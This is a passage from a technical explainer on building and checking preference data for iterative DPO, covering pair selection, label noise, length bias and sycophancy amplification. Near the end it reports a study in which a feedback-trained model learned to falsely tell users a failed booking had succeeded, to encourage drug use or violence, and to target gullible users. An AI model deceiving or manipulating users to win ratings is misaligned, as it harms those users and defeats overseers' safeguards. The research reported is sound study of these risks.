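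The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over five runs. The stored pairs come from UltraFeedback. For the mixed pairs, the starting policy wrote five responses to each prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote a sixth and scored all six.

| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, stored pairs | 20.6% | 28.2% |
| WPO, stored pairs | 24.4% | 33.8% |
| DPO, mixed pairs | 37.9% | 44.2% |
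| WPO, mixed pairs | 42.0% | 45.8% |
| WPO, mixed pairs plus some stored ones | 43.1% | 48.6% |

Reweighting the stored pairs added about four to six points, and replacing them added 16 or 17. The replacements also came from a stronger writer and a stronger annotator, so the freshness of their responses doesn't explain the whole difference. Zhou and colleagues say that WPO does not close the gap to on-policy data.

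In the last row, the researchers used stored pairs for the prompts that had produced no usable new pair. This raised Llama's score by nearly three points. Mistral's rose by about one, which is within the variation between runs. Old pairs may be most valuable for prompts that lack usable new ones.

**Relabelling old data.** If the guidelines have changed, the old label may be wrong. Suppose annotators now prefer the unrhymed poem because the rhyming one is full of clichés. With the original reference, the reversed pair has a loss of 1.70 and a weight of 0.082, more than four times as much as before and in the opposite direction. Keeping the wrong label would therefore forgo a large correction and continue to train the policy in the wrong direction. Teams can avoid some relabelling by leaving the guidelines alone. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a production chatbot, credits consistent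 guidelines for its newer reward models staying accurate on older batches. Relabelling makes sense when a model does the judging. A person needs about as long to judge an old pair as a new one, and the policy rarely writes poems like those in the old pair.

**Keeping the prompt and regenerating the responses** discards the old judgement but makes the pair fully on-policy. In *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024) did this for programming problems, which were in short supply. Each round added new problems to the old ones, and the policy wrote new solutions to all of them.

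Regenerating responses to the same prompts helps less each time. Researchers trained one maths model on the same 300,000 prompts in every round, and its accuracy on MATH went from 66.7% to 67.8%, then 68.6%, then 68.2%. Another model got new prompts in each of five rounds and improved every time, from 55.0% to 57.8%. The models differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of new prompts, but Jiao and colleagues have a plausible explanation. As a policy improves, it solves more of the old problems on every attempt, which leaves no wrong solution to reject. The hardest problems still have no correct solution to choose, and the problems that yield both kinds of solution run out.

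The birthday poem can fail in the same two ways. If every new poem rhymes, the prompt is no longer useful for training the policy to rhyme, but the team can keep it as a test. If none of them rhyme, the old rhyming poem may be the only good example available, and the team could ask an annotator to compare it with one of the new failures. WPO offers some indirect support for such a mixed pair. Zhou and colleagues found that basing the weight on the rejected response alone worked about as well as the full method, while basing it on the chosen response alone usually did worse than plain DPO. Whether the policy would write the rejected response seems to matter more than whether it would write the chosen one.

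## Building and checking each new batch

The next training set combines the old pairs worth keeping with new ones. To build the new pairs, a team starts with a list of prompts and decides where the answers come from, which two answers to compare and which comparisons to discard.

### Choosing prompts

*Tulu 3* (2024) gives one of the fullest public accounts of how an open project builds its preference data. The Tülu 3 team took prompts from users' conversations with chatbots, from volunteers and from older collections of language tasks. To fill gaps, the team had GPT-4o write more prompts, drawing on about 250,000 invented personas to keep the prompts varied. The final training sets held 271,409 preference pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter one.

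More distinct prompts improved the results, but more pairs per prompt did not. UltraFeedback has four responses to each of its roughly 64,000 prompts, so each prompt has six possible pairs. Training on all six (383,000 pairs in total) gave about the same average performance as training on one pair per prompt, with slightly lower scores on three benchmarks. Prompts that the model hadn't seen in supervised fine-tuning worked slightly better than reused ones, although the best mixture contained both.

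Exact duplicates are easy to find, but near-duplicates take more work. For Llama 3's fine-tuning data, Meta grouped similar dialogues and sorted each group by quality times difficulty. It then went through each group in order, keeping only dialogues that weren't too similar to any already kept. A team running DPO in rounds could do the same with its prompts and include those from earlier rounds in the comparison.

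Rare kinds of request also need to be sampled deliberately, since a random sample mostly contains common ones. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a human-labelled dataset, sampled prompts separately by topic and complexity, and by language for code and multilingual requests.

### Who writes the responses and who compares them

Meta had people compare responses for Llama 3. After each round, it deployed several models trained on different data mixtures and collected responses to each prompt from two of them. Annotators marked the better response as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. They could then improve it by editing the text or telling the model what to fix. An edited response ranked above the original chosen one, which ranked above the rejected one, so one prompt could supply three pairs. Meta trained only on pairs graded "significantly better" or "better".

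Two different models are less likely to give near-identical responses than one model sampled twice, and developers can use the grades to drop near-ties, from which Llama 2's reward models learned little. Editing can also produce a better training response than any the policy would have generated. But if an edit changes only one sentence, the original and edited responses are almost identical, and training on that pair can easily lower the probability of both. Pairing the edited response with the rejected one instead reduces that risk.

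*HelpSteer3-Preference* also used two different models per prompt, from a pool of 17, and had three to five people judge each pair. It dropped a pair if anyone said neither response was valid, and for each remaining pair it kept the three judgements that agreed most. Keeping only those three removes careless judgements but makes the annotators look more certain than they were.

Tülu 3 used GPT-4o instead of people to rate responses. Four models from a large pool answered each prompt, and GPT-4o scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest average became the chosen response, and a random lower-rated one became the rejected response. For some prompts, Tülu 3's own fine-tuned model wrote one of the two responses, and including these pairs improved average performance. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* puts the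 cost of the GPT-4o ratings at about $10,000, or roughly four cents per prompt.

*LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent open release, a family of Japanese models. The fine-tuned version of each model generated all four responses to each prompt, at a temperature of 1.0, so the 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models have separate preference datasets. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, scored the responses from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, or from 1 to 5 for safety on safety prompts. The project ran DPO only once, so the data was on-policy only at the start of training.

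The choice among strong judges seems to matter little. The Tülu 3 team had five models label the same 10,000 prompts and responses, and the policies trained on their labels averaged between 56.6 and 57.3 across the team's benchmarks. A judge's benchmark score doesn't always predict how good the resulting policies will be. In *AIR* (2025), a reward model scored 94.3 on a standard test of judging and a general chat model scored 84.0, but the chat model's labels produced policies that were 1.4 points better on average.

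Checking a sample of labels against human judgments takes comparatively little work. *TaP* (2025) did this with 300 prompts and allowed ties. Human annotators agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points for 300 pairs.

### How many responses, and which two

Drawing more responses gives a better best response, with diminishing returns. If a reward model's scores for one prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the averages are:

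| Responses drawn | Best score, above the mean | Gap between best and worst | Gap between best and a random other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03σ | 2.06σ | 1.37σ |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 2.33σ | 1.45σ |
| 16 | 1.77σ | 3.53σ | 1.88σ |
| 200 | 2.75σ | 5.49σ | 2.76σ |

Going from 4 responses to 16 raises the best score by 0.74σ. The next 184 responses add only about 1σ more.

Sampling more responses per prompt can do harm if the worst response is always the rejected one. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) drew between 5 and 200 responses per prompt and paired the best with the worst. Across four models, larger samples did not steadily improve results, and with Llama-3-8B-Instruct the results got clearly worse.

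To find out why, they drew 200 responses per prompt and picked seven: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They trained a separate policy on each of the 21 possible pairings. Pairing a response 2σ above the mean with one 2σ below it usually worked best. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained this way reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, about three points higher than when it was trained on the best and worst responses. When the rejected response was 1σ above the mean, the win rate was only 34.6%.

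The best-and-worst pairs had the lowest training loss, so they were probably too easy. The worst of 200 responses may well have an obvious flaw that the policy hardly needs to learn to avoid.

Xiao and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the best of all the responses and rejecting the worst of a random five. They use the worst of five to approximate a response 2σ below the mean, but under a normal distribution it averages only 1.2σ below. The rule still worked, perhaps because the gap between the chosen and rejected responses averages 3.9σ with 200 responses, close to the 4σ of the best pairing.

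A team can also vary the number of responses it samples for each prompt. *BEACON* (2025) starts with three and draws up to 16, depending on the scores so far. It needed fewer responses in later rounds of DPO.

Another option is to choose which responses to label. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that pairs selected by active learning beat the original UltraFeedback, Skywork and Tülu 3 preference data built from the same prompts. Active selection may not explain the whole gain, because the new and old datasets also differ in which models generated the responses. The Tülu 3 team found that new responses and labels for existing prompts improved results even without active selection. The result may therefore be compatible with the finding of Oh and colleagues that active selection rarely beats random selection in online DPO.

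### Does the chosen response matter more?

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied the chosen and rejected responses separately. They gathered five responses of different quality to each prompt, as scored by a reward model, and trained Tülu 3's fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model on different combinations. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs:

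| Chosen response | Rejected response | Open Assistant prompts | UltraFeedback prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| Best | Worst | 20.9% | 36.5% |
| Best | High | 19.6% | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 17.4% | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 17.0% | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 15.2% | 25.8% |

On the UltraFeedback prompts, improving the chosen response from low to best quality added 10.7 points, while lowering the rejected response from high to worst added only 2.9. On the maths benchmark GSM8K, models trained on the different UltraFeedback combinations of chosen and rejected responses all scored within about two points of each other.

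Improving the chosen response also widens the gap between it and the rejected one, so Pan and colleagues tested the gap separately. With the same chosen responses, widening the average gap from 1.3 to 4.5 points on the reward model's scale raised the win rate by 0.8 percentage points. With similar gaps, higher-quality chosen responses raised it by 7 to 9 percentage points.

Their explanation starts from the policy that DPO is aiming for. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses come independently from two distributions, π_c and π_r. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

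$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The two distributions have equal and opposite effects in this formula. But replacing bad rejected responses with even worse ones barely changes the ideal policy if neither kind ever appears among the chosen responses, because the ratio is zero for both.

They also prove that DPO comes close to ordinary fine-tuning in one special case: the chosen responses are fixed, the current policy writes every rejected one, and β is small. At the start of training, all pairs have about the same weight, so the average push from the rejected responses depends on

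$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\nabla \log \pi(y\mid x) = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y\mid x) = 0$$

When the rejected responses are random samples from the policy, the pushes away from them cancel out on average, leaving only the push towards the chosen responses. In a test on the UltraFeedback prompts, this kind of DPO reached 37.6%, and fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone reached 35.8%. Most iterative DPO instead rejects the *worst* of several samples, and those pushes don't cancel.

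Other results suggest that the rejected response matters more than it appears from the table. When Pan and colleagues made 10% of the data on-policy, with rejected responses from the policy itself, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, a larger gain than any they got by changing the rejected response's quality. When the chosen responses were poor, the same change added only 1.9 points. The benefit of on-policy rejected responses fits the finding from WPO, the reweighting method, that a pair's value depends largely on whether the policy would write the rejected response.

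Xiao and colleagues also lost more than 13 points when the response they used as the rejected one was too good. One policy wrote all their responses, while several models wrote those in Pan and colleagues' data. Different models probably give visibly different answers even when their scores are close, so a small score gap may do less harm in Pan and colleagues' data. Delta learning is another exception because its chosen responses were worse than the policy's own.

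### Hard pairs

Researchers disagree most about which finished pairs to keep. Three papers from 2025 give advice that can't all be right in general:

| Study | Pairs to keep | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | The easiest half | Loss under copies of the model trained on other pairs |
| Qi and colleagues | The hardest tenth | Implicit reward gap under a different, already aligned model |
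| Deng and colleagues | Those with the widest margins | Reward-model scores combined with implicit rewards |

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) split the training data in half at random, trained a model on each half with DPO, and measured its loss on each pair in the other half. They did this three times and classed pairs with a high average loss as difficult. Training on only the easiest half of UltraFeedback raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 27.1% for a Mistral 7B model and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama 3 8B.

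Gao and colleagues think the decline happens because the most difficult pairs exceed the model's ability, and larger models did handle more of them. On a smaller dataset, the best share of pairs to keep was 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Wrong labels don't seem to be the main reason for the decline, since reversing the labels of the most difficult 40% of pairs didn't prevent it. The method takes a lot of compute to repeat every round, because six training runs on half the data use as much as three full ones.

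Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, keep almost exactly the pairs that Gao and colleagues remove. They train on the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit reward gaps, since a small or negative gap means a high DPO loss. They argue that the model learns the most from these pairs because DPO gives them the largest weight.

The results, again as length-controlled win rates, are less dramatic than the advice:

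| Dataset | All pairs | Hardest 10% | Random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.8% | 17.9% | 16.6% |
| Skywork | 18.1% | 20.6% | 19.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 18.4% | 17.5% |
| RLHFlow | 18.7% | 19.9% | 18.6% |

The clearest finding is that most of the pairs were redundant. Training on a random tenth of them worked nearly as well as training on the full dataset, and better on Skywork. Choosing the hardest pairs instead of random ones added about one point. The results are hard to compare with others because the setups differ. Qi and colleagues report a win rate of 2.6% for the starting model, while the Tülu 3 team and Pan and colleagues report over 12% for the same model.

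In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) favour pairs with wide margins because narrow margins are more likely to be noise. In iterative DPO, they improved performance by roughly 3% while training on a quarter of the new pairs.

Part of the conflict arises because "gap" can mean two different measurements. The reward model's gap estimates how much better one response is than the other, while the implicit reward gap measures how much a trained policy already favours that response. If the reward model's gap is wide and the implicit gap is narrow, the pair probably shows a clear preference that the policy hasn't learned. If both are narrow, the pair is probably a near-tie. If the two gaps clearly favour different responses, someone should read the pair, because either the reward model or the policy could be wrong. None of the three papers tests a rule that looks for pairs with a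 wide reward model gap and a narrow implicit gap. Trying one in a loop would take little extra work, because the previous round's policy and reference model can be used to calculate the implicit rewards.

### Wrong labels

Studies of label noise usually swap the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of pairs. *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) swapped 20% of pairs, and DPO's accuracy on test pairs fell from 64% to 58% on Anthropic's dialogue data and from 68% to 64% on SHP. *PLC-DPO* (2026) swapped up to 30%.

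Random errors are relatively harmless. If annotators would prefer response A 90% of the time and 20% of labels are then reversed, the labels still favor A 74% of the time, so the policy learns a weaker version of the right preference. Real errors tend to be systematic. An annotator who always picks the longer response when unsure will teach the policy to write longer responses, however many labels the team collects. Developers can therefore learn little from experiments with randomly swapped labels about the errors that should worry them most.

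One training method for noisy data needs a small set of trusted pairs. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes a cautious way to clean that set, in which a label is reversed only if three different language models all judge it to be wrong. If a dataset has separate ratings for several qualities, a team can also look for conflicts between those ratings. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) found that training on the pairs with the least conflict worked better than training on all the pairs.

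### Ties, length and format

LLM-jp-4's filters are a good example of simple, fully documented rules. Liu and colleagues kept a helpfulness pair only if the best response scored above 6 out of 10 and the worst scored at least 2 points lower. For safety pairs, they required a best score above 3 out of 5 and a gap of at least 1 point. If several responses tied for worst, they randomly chose up to two and made a pair with each. They also removed pairs in which one final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

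The formula for DPO's ideal policy shows why differences in length and format between chosen and rejected responses are worth filtering out. Suppose 60% of the chosen responses are bulleted lists but only 30% of the rejected ones are, and format has nothing to do with quality. The formula's ratio of chosen to rejected frequency is 0.6/0.3 = 2 for lists and 0.4/0.7 = 0.57 for prose, which favours lists by a factor of 3.5. With β = 0.1, the formula raises that factor to the tenth power, giving about 276,000. Real training moves in this direction but stops long before reaching that value. Even so, a policy that started with equal numbers of lists and paragraphs could end up writing mostly lists.

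Filtering pairs one at a time may not remove such an imbalance, so a team should also compare the chosen and rejected responses as groups. *DCRM* (2025) scores each possible pair by its reward gap relative to how different the two texts are, and selects the pair with the highest score rather than the one with the widest gap. This method favours pairs in which a small change in the text makes a large difference to quality. It may also favour very similar responses, which can make likelihood displacement worse.

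Every filter also changes the mixture of tasks. The dataset for LLM-jp-4's 8-billion-parameter model has 5,000 pairs from one set of maths problems at the low reasoning setting but only 874 at the high setting, possibly because longer reasoning led to more ties. For Llama 3's fine-tuning data for code, Meta kept only examples that a judge model gave full marks. Benchmark scores fell at first because the filter had removed too many hard prompts. Counting the pairs in each category before and after every filter would catch both problems.

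### What to record for each pair

A file with only a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response is enough to run DPO. It isn't enough to correct a mistake later. The table shows a fuller record for the student who asks how to answer a professor's email:

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and source | Full conversation; user logs, March | Removing a source, finding duplicates |
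| Both responses | Full text, including any edit | Relabelling |
| Generating models and settings | Round-three policy, temperature 1.0; round-two policy, 0.7 | Telling on-policy from off-policy data |
| Log-probabilities when sampled | −61.2 and −58.7 | Importance weights |
| Annotator | Person 118, or the judge model's exact version and prompt | Finding a careless or biased annotator |
| Guideline version | 2.1 | Finding labels made under old rules |
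| Date and round | 14 April, round four | Tracing a change in behaviour |
| Score or strength | "Slightly better"; votes 2 to 1 | Removing near-ties |
| Licence | Internal training only | Deciding what to release |
| Privacy status | Consent given, names removed | Honouring a deletion request |

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) adds descriptive fields to preference pairs, including the task category, how objective and controversial the question is, and what a good answer should contain. Its judge models receive these fields when they label a pair.

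The licence field needs to record more than the licence named on the dataset's download page. LLM-jp checks which models helped to make a dataset, because some companies' terms restrict using their models' outputs to train competing models. It rejects a dataset made with an unsuitable model, even if the dataset's own licence is permissive. Its five release levels specify whether the project may use the data for internal models, use it for public models, show it in search results or redistribute it.

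Projects can reach different decisions about the same source. The Tülu 3 team excluded ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, because the users who shared them hadn't agreed to their use in training, but *HelpSteer3-Preference* took its code and multilingual prompts from ShareGPT. If a team records the source of every prompt, it can reverse a decision about a source without rebuilding the dataset.

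### Held-out pairs and contaminated benchmarks

Teams usually hold out some pairs to test the policy or reward model, and they should split the data by prompt. Suppose a dataset has six pairs per prompt and the team holds out a random 10% of the pairs. Almost every held-out pair will share its prompt, and often a response, with a pair in the training set, so accuracy will look better than it would on new prompts.

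To keep each prompt on the same side of the training and held-out split in every round, the team can compute a hash of the prompt, a number that depends only on its text, and hold out every prompt whose hash falls in a fixed range. Near-duplicates have different hashes, so the team should group them first and hash one identifier for each group. A conversation with several labelled turns also needs a single identifier so that all its turns stay on the same side.

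Checking for benchmark questions takes a separate search. The Tülu 3 team looked for runs of eight tokens shared between training prompts and test questions. A test question counted as overlapping if the runs it shared with a single training prompt covered more than half of its tokens. For a 40-token question, a shared passage of 21 tokens would be enough. The team considered a training dataset contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of any benchmark's questions. They then removed either the whole dataset or just the matching prompts, which made up 11.3% of one maths dataset.

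This method catches maths problems that differ only in their numbers, but it can miss paraphrases. The team also tried comparing prompts by meaning, but found it hard to tell a paraphrase from a different question on the same topic. Each round of the loop brings new prompts, so the search has to be run again.

### What went wrong in UltraFeedback

These checks matter even for a popular dataset like UltraFeedback. According to Sun and colleagues, its 63,967 prompts include some from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. A developer who trains on UltraFeedback and then reports a TruthfulQA score is partly testing on the training data. The Tülu 3 team removed these prompts and those from ShareGPT, which left 41,635 prompts.

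Some of the labels were wrong as well. Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, found hundreds of responses in UltraFeedback that had the top overall score of 10 but a highly negative written critique. The popular binarized version of the dataset picks the response with the highest overall score, so it marked some very poor responses as chosen. Argilla could spot the error because UltraFeedback stored the critiques next to the scores. It fixed the problem by ignoring the overall score and averaging the ratings for individual qualities, and Tülu 3 adopted the same method.

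As a result, "trained on UltraFeedback" can refer to several datasets. A team should give each release a version number, never change a published version, and record which prompts and labels changed since the previous release. It should also record which versions each policy was trained on.

These records also make it possible to trace a bad behaviour. Suppose users complain that the latest policy turns every answer into a bulleted list:

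1. Run the saved policy from each round on the same prompts and count the lists. If the share is 35% after round two and 80% after round three, start with round three's batch.
2. Count lists among the chosen and rejected responses in that batch.
3. Break the counts down by annotator, guideline version, prompt source and generating model. The imbalance may come almost entirely from pairs labelled under a new guideline that asks for "clear structure".
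4. Return to the policy from round two and train it again without those pairs. For comparison, also train it without the same number of random pairs.

Only the fourth step tests the cause, since a new judge model or a new set of prompts may have arrived in the same week as the new guideline. If removing the pairs solves the problem, the team should also check the later batches, because a policy that already favoured lists wrote their responses.

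## How errors grow from round to round

In iterative DPO, a mistake in one batch affects the responses in the next. Suppose 5% of a policy's responses flatter the user, and annotators like flattery slightly more than it deserves. Training makes flattery more common, so the next batch has more flattering responses for annotators to reward.

Even a small preference can have a large effect. If flattery adds 0.1 to a response's reward, annotators pick a flattering response over an equally good plain one 52.5% of the time. With β = 0.1, exact training and a reference model that moves forward every round, the odds of flattery multiply by e (about 2.7) each time:

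| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering responses | 5% | 13% | 28% | 51% |
| Pairs with one flattering and one plain response | 10% | 22% | 40% | 50% |

With a fixed reference, the share would stay at 13%. The bottom row matters because annotators can express a preference about flattery only in mixed pairs, which become scarce again once flattery is common. If 95% of responses flatter the user, only 10% of random pairs include one that doesn't, so a team that notices the problem late has few comparisons for correcting the policy.

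Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this path for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They show that the direction of drift depends on the covariance between agreeing with the user and the learned reward, measured on the starting policy's responses. For a trait that a response either has or lacks, the covariance is

$$p(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}\big)$$

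where p is the share of responses with the trait and the r̄ terms are average rewards. A trait can therefore spread even if annotators don't care about it. It's enough that flattering responses also tend to be better organised.

The remedy depends on the kind of error. Collecting more labels helps with random mistakes but not with a consistent bias. Loss of variety leaves annotators comparing near-identical responses, so chance and minor habits decide more of their choices, even though the loss isn't itself a labelling error.

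### Random errors and the reference model

Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, tested how random label errors accumulate over three rounds of DPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using the latest policy as the reference each time. They labelled the responses with a reward model, then reversed a random share of the labels. The table gives win rates against the starting model, with GPT-4.1-nano as judge. The second column is the share of correct labels minus the share of reversed ones.

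| Labels reversed | Signal left | DPO, round 1 | DPO, round 2 | DPO, round 3 | Merged reference, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 80% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 40% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 0% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| 70% | −40% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 46.4% |

In the first round, noise reduced the gain about as much as expected. Clean labels put the policy 8.2 points above an even result, and reversing 30% of the labels cut that to 3.0 points, or 37% of the clean-label gain. By the third round, the gain was 13.9 points with clean labels and 3.2 with 30% reversed, or only 23%. In the bottom row, most of the labels are wrong, so the errors behave more like a steady bias than noise, and the results get worse every round.

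With 10% of labels reversed, the win rate fell from 61.5% to 59.7%, which is within sampling error for 1,000 test prompts. But on prompts from another dataset it fell from 57.4% to 51.1%, so the decline is probably real.

Fu and Xue blame the moving reference. Once a mistake has changed the policy, it becomes part of the next reference model, and the DPO loss no longer treats it as a departure. Their remedy, TPMM-DPO, builds the next reference by averaging the weights of all the policies so far:

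$$\theta_{\text{ref}} = \sum_t \alpha_t\,\theta_t, \qquad \alpha_t \ge 0, \quad \sum_t \alpha_t = 1$$

The method learns the proportions α_t by training the merged model to favour chosen responses over rejected ones. An extra term discourages it from relying on a single policy. With 10% of labels reversed, the win rate was 68.4% with that term and 63.0% without it. A plain average of the policies gave 63.7%, and an existing loss that corrects for reversed labels gave 65.9%.

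Merging added 6.9 points even with clean labels, so it must do more than limit noise. A reference built partly from earlier policies also keeps the new policy closer to where it started. A run with the reference fixed at the starting model would have helped separate the two effects. The bottom rows show that merging can't make up for labels that are mostly wrong.

### Longer answers every round

Length is the best-documented bias in iterative DPO. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained OpenChat-3.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, for three rounds, using a reward model to label preferences. Its average response on AlpacaEval 2 grew from 1,376 characters to about 5,600, nearly three times the length of GPT-4's. When asked why the moon is visible during the day, the model included sections on lunar eclipses and equinoxes.

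Their correction adds the difference in length to the margin inside the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta h_\pi(y_c) - \beta h_\pi(y_r) + \alpha\,(|y_c| - |y_r|)\big)$$

With α = 0.02 per token, a chosen response that is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a margin of 1, which lowers the pair's initial weight from 0.5β to 0.27β. If the chosen response is 50 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73β. The policy therefore learns most from pairs in which the shorter response was chosen, and a pair whose chosen response is 200 tokens longer has almost no influence.

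| Policy | Average length (characters) | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1,376 | 17.7% | 12.4% |
| Round 1, before the correction begins | 2,058 | 29.4% | 30.5% |
| Round 2, corrected | 1,938 | 42.1% | 41.7% |
| Round 3, corrected | 2,045 | 50.5% | 50.3% |
| Round 3, never corrected | about 5,600 | 45.5% | 57.6% |

The uncorrected policy had the highest raw win rate, so a team watching only that number would have picked it. Even with length controlled, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 73.7% after the first round to 65.8% after the third. The corrected policy also scored 20.7% on Arena-Hard, slightly below the 22.1% of ordinary offline DPO.

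Shen and colleagues think the similarity of a policy's own responses contributes to the problem. Similar responses are hard to rank, but DPO still trains the policy to favor the chosen one. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the chosen and rejected responses in UltraFeedback had an average similarity of 0.64, compared with 0.86 for pairs that Mistral-7B wrote itself. When the researchers replaced the UltraFeedback pairs with Mistral's own and kept the same annotator, the length of responses after one round of DPO rose from 1,623 to 2,198 characters.

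Their loss gives more weight to pairs in which the reference model already favoured the chosen response. Longer responses usually have lower total log-probabilities, so this weighting acts partly as a length penalty. When they divided each response's log-probability by its length, their loop produced much longer responses.

### Do loops amplify every trait?

Annotators often favour long answers, so it isn't surprising that answers get longer. A more worrying possibility is that any quirk grows once a model trains on its own outputs. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found that this is usually false. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation has no further effect.)

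Researchers gave each starting model one of seven traits, such as "bliss" (a mystical, effusive tone), "lucky" (superstitious optimism), misanthropy or sycophancy. Each new model then trained on its predecessor's outputs, and GPT-4o-mini scored the trait out of 100. When the models simply imitated those outputs, the trait usually persisted or faded. When the training data consisted of generated documents, the trait rose by 15 points or more in only 12 of 270 runs.

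Amplification was also rare and fragile with chat responses. The researchers reran the cases that had amplified, using new random seeds. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 repeats that reused the model first given the trait, but in only 1 of 170 that also retrained that model. Where a trait did grow, the text often became incoherent, and one model ended up writing almost nothing but emojis.

DPO gave a different result. In each round, the latest policy wrote the chosen responses and the initial model wrote the rejected ones. Training continued from the latest policy, which also served as the reference model. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, bliss grew strongly, lucky grew in most settings, misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment barely changed. Taking the rejected responses from a more recent policy didn't prevent the growth.

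Restarting from the initial model every round mostly prevented errors from growing. Lucky and misanthropy stayed roughly flat, except that lucky rose when the researchers combined a large batch with a constant learning rate, and even then it stopped rising after the second round. This fits Wolf and colleagues' RLHF simulations, in which restarting was also the most reliable choice.

Restarting might lose most of its benefit if rounds were much longer. Let h be the latest policy's log-ratio to the initial model. By the formula for DPO's ideal policy, exact training on these chosen and rejected responses would multiply h by 1 + 1/β when the policy continues and by 1/β when it restarts. At β = 0.1, those factors are 11 and 10, so restarting would hardly help. It did help in the main experiments because each round had only 20 to 80 small updates, which could move a policy only a short distance.

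These experiments had no annotator. Every pair favoured the newest policy over the oldest, which built in a consistent preference for the trait. The DPO runs didn't include sycophancy. The experiments show how a steady preference accumulates, but not how often real annotators have one. In an ordinary loop, both responses come from the same policy, so they usually differ less in the trait. The evidence therefore supports the claim that DPO can amplify a trait when the labels keep favouring it and each round builds on the last, but not the broader claim that loops generally amplify traits.

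Loss of variety doesn't seem to have driven the growth. The branching factor (roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each point in a response) rose along with the lucky trait and fell sharply only in the three runs that became much less coherent. In a bliss run, the judge's coherence score dropped only a little even though the average sentence had become very short.

### When users supply the labels

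Feedback from users, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, is an attractive source of data for iterative retraining because it costs developers almost nothing and is always about the deployed policy. But the users are then the annotators, and some of them may reward responses that harm them.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran such a loop with simulated users. They used KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single responses marked good or bad. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training, learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds:

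- When a booking tool failed, the policy told users that their booking had succeeded, because they gave poor ratings to error messages.
- When users wanted support for drug use or violence, it encouraged them.
- When users asked political questions, it agreed with whatever view it could infer, however extreme.

In the therapy conversations, the researchers then made only 2% of users responsive to harmful encouragement. The policy learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This still happened when the descriptions didn't call the users gullible.

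Two safeguards worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety data, even as 75% of the training mixture, improved scores on standard safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful therapy responses. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings, but in the booking task the policy stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, and showed none when 2% of users were affected.

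The users were simulated, and the researchers designed their ratings to be exploitable, so the experiment doesn't measure how common such users are. Paid annotators are harder to exploit because the policy usually has no information about them. But Williams and colleagues point out that annotators who write their own prompts reveal something about themselves, and a policy could learn to use it. Several loops in earlier sections have annotators write their own prompts.

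### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

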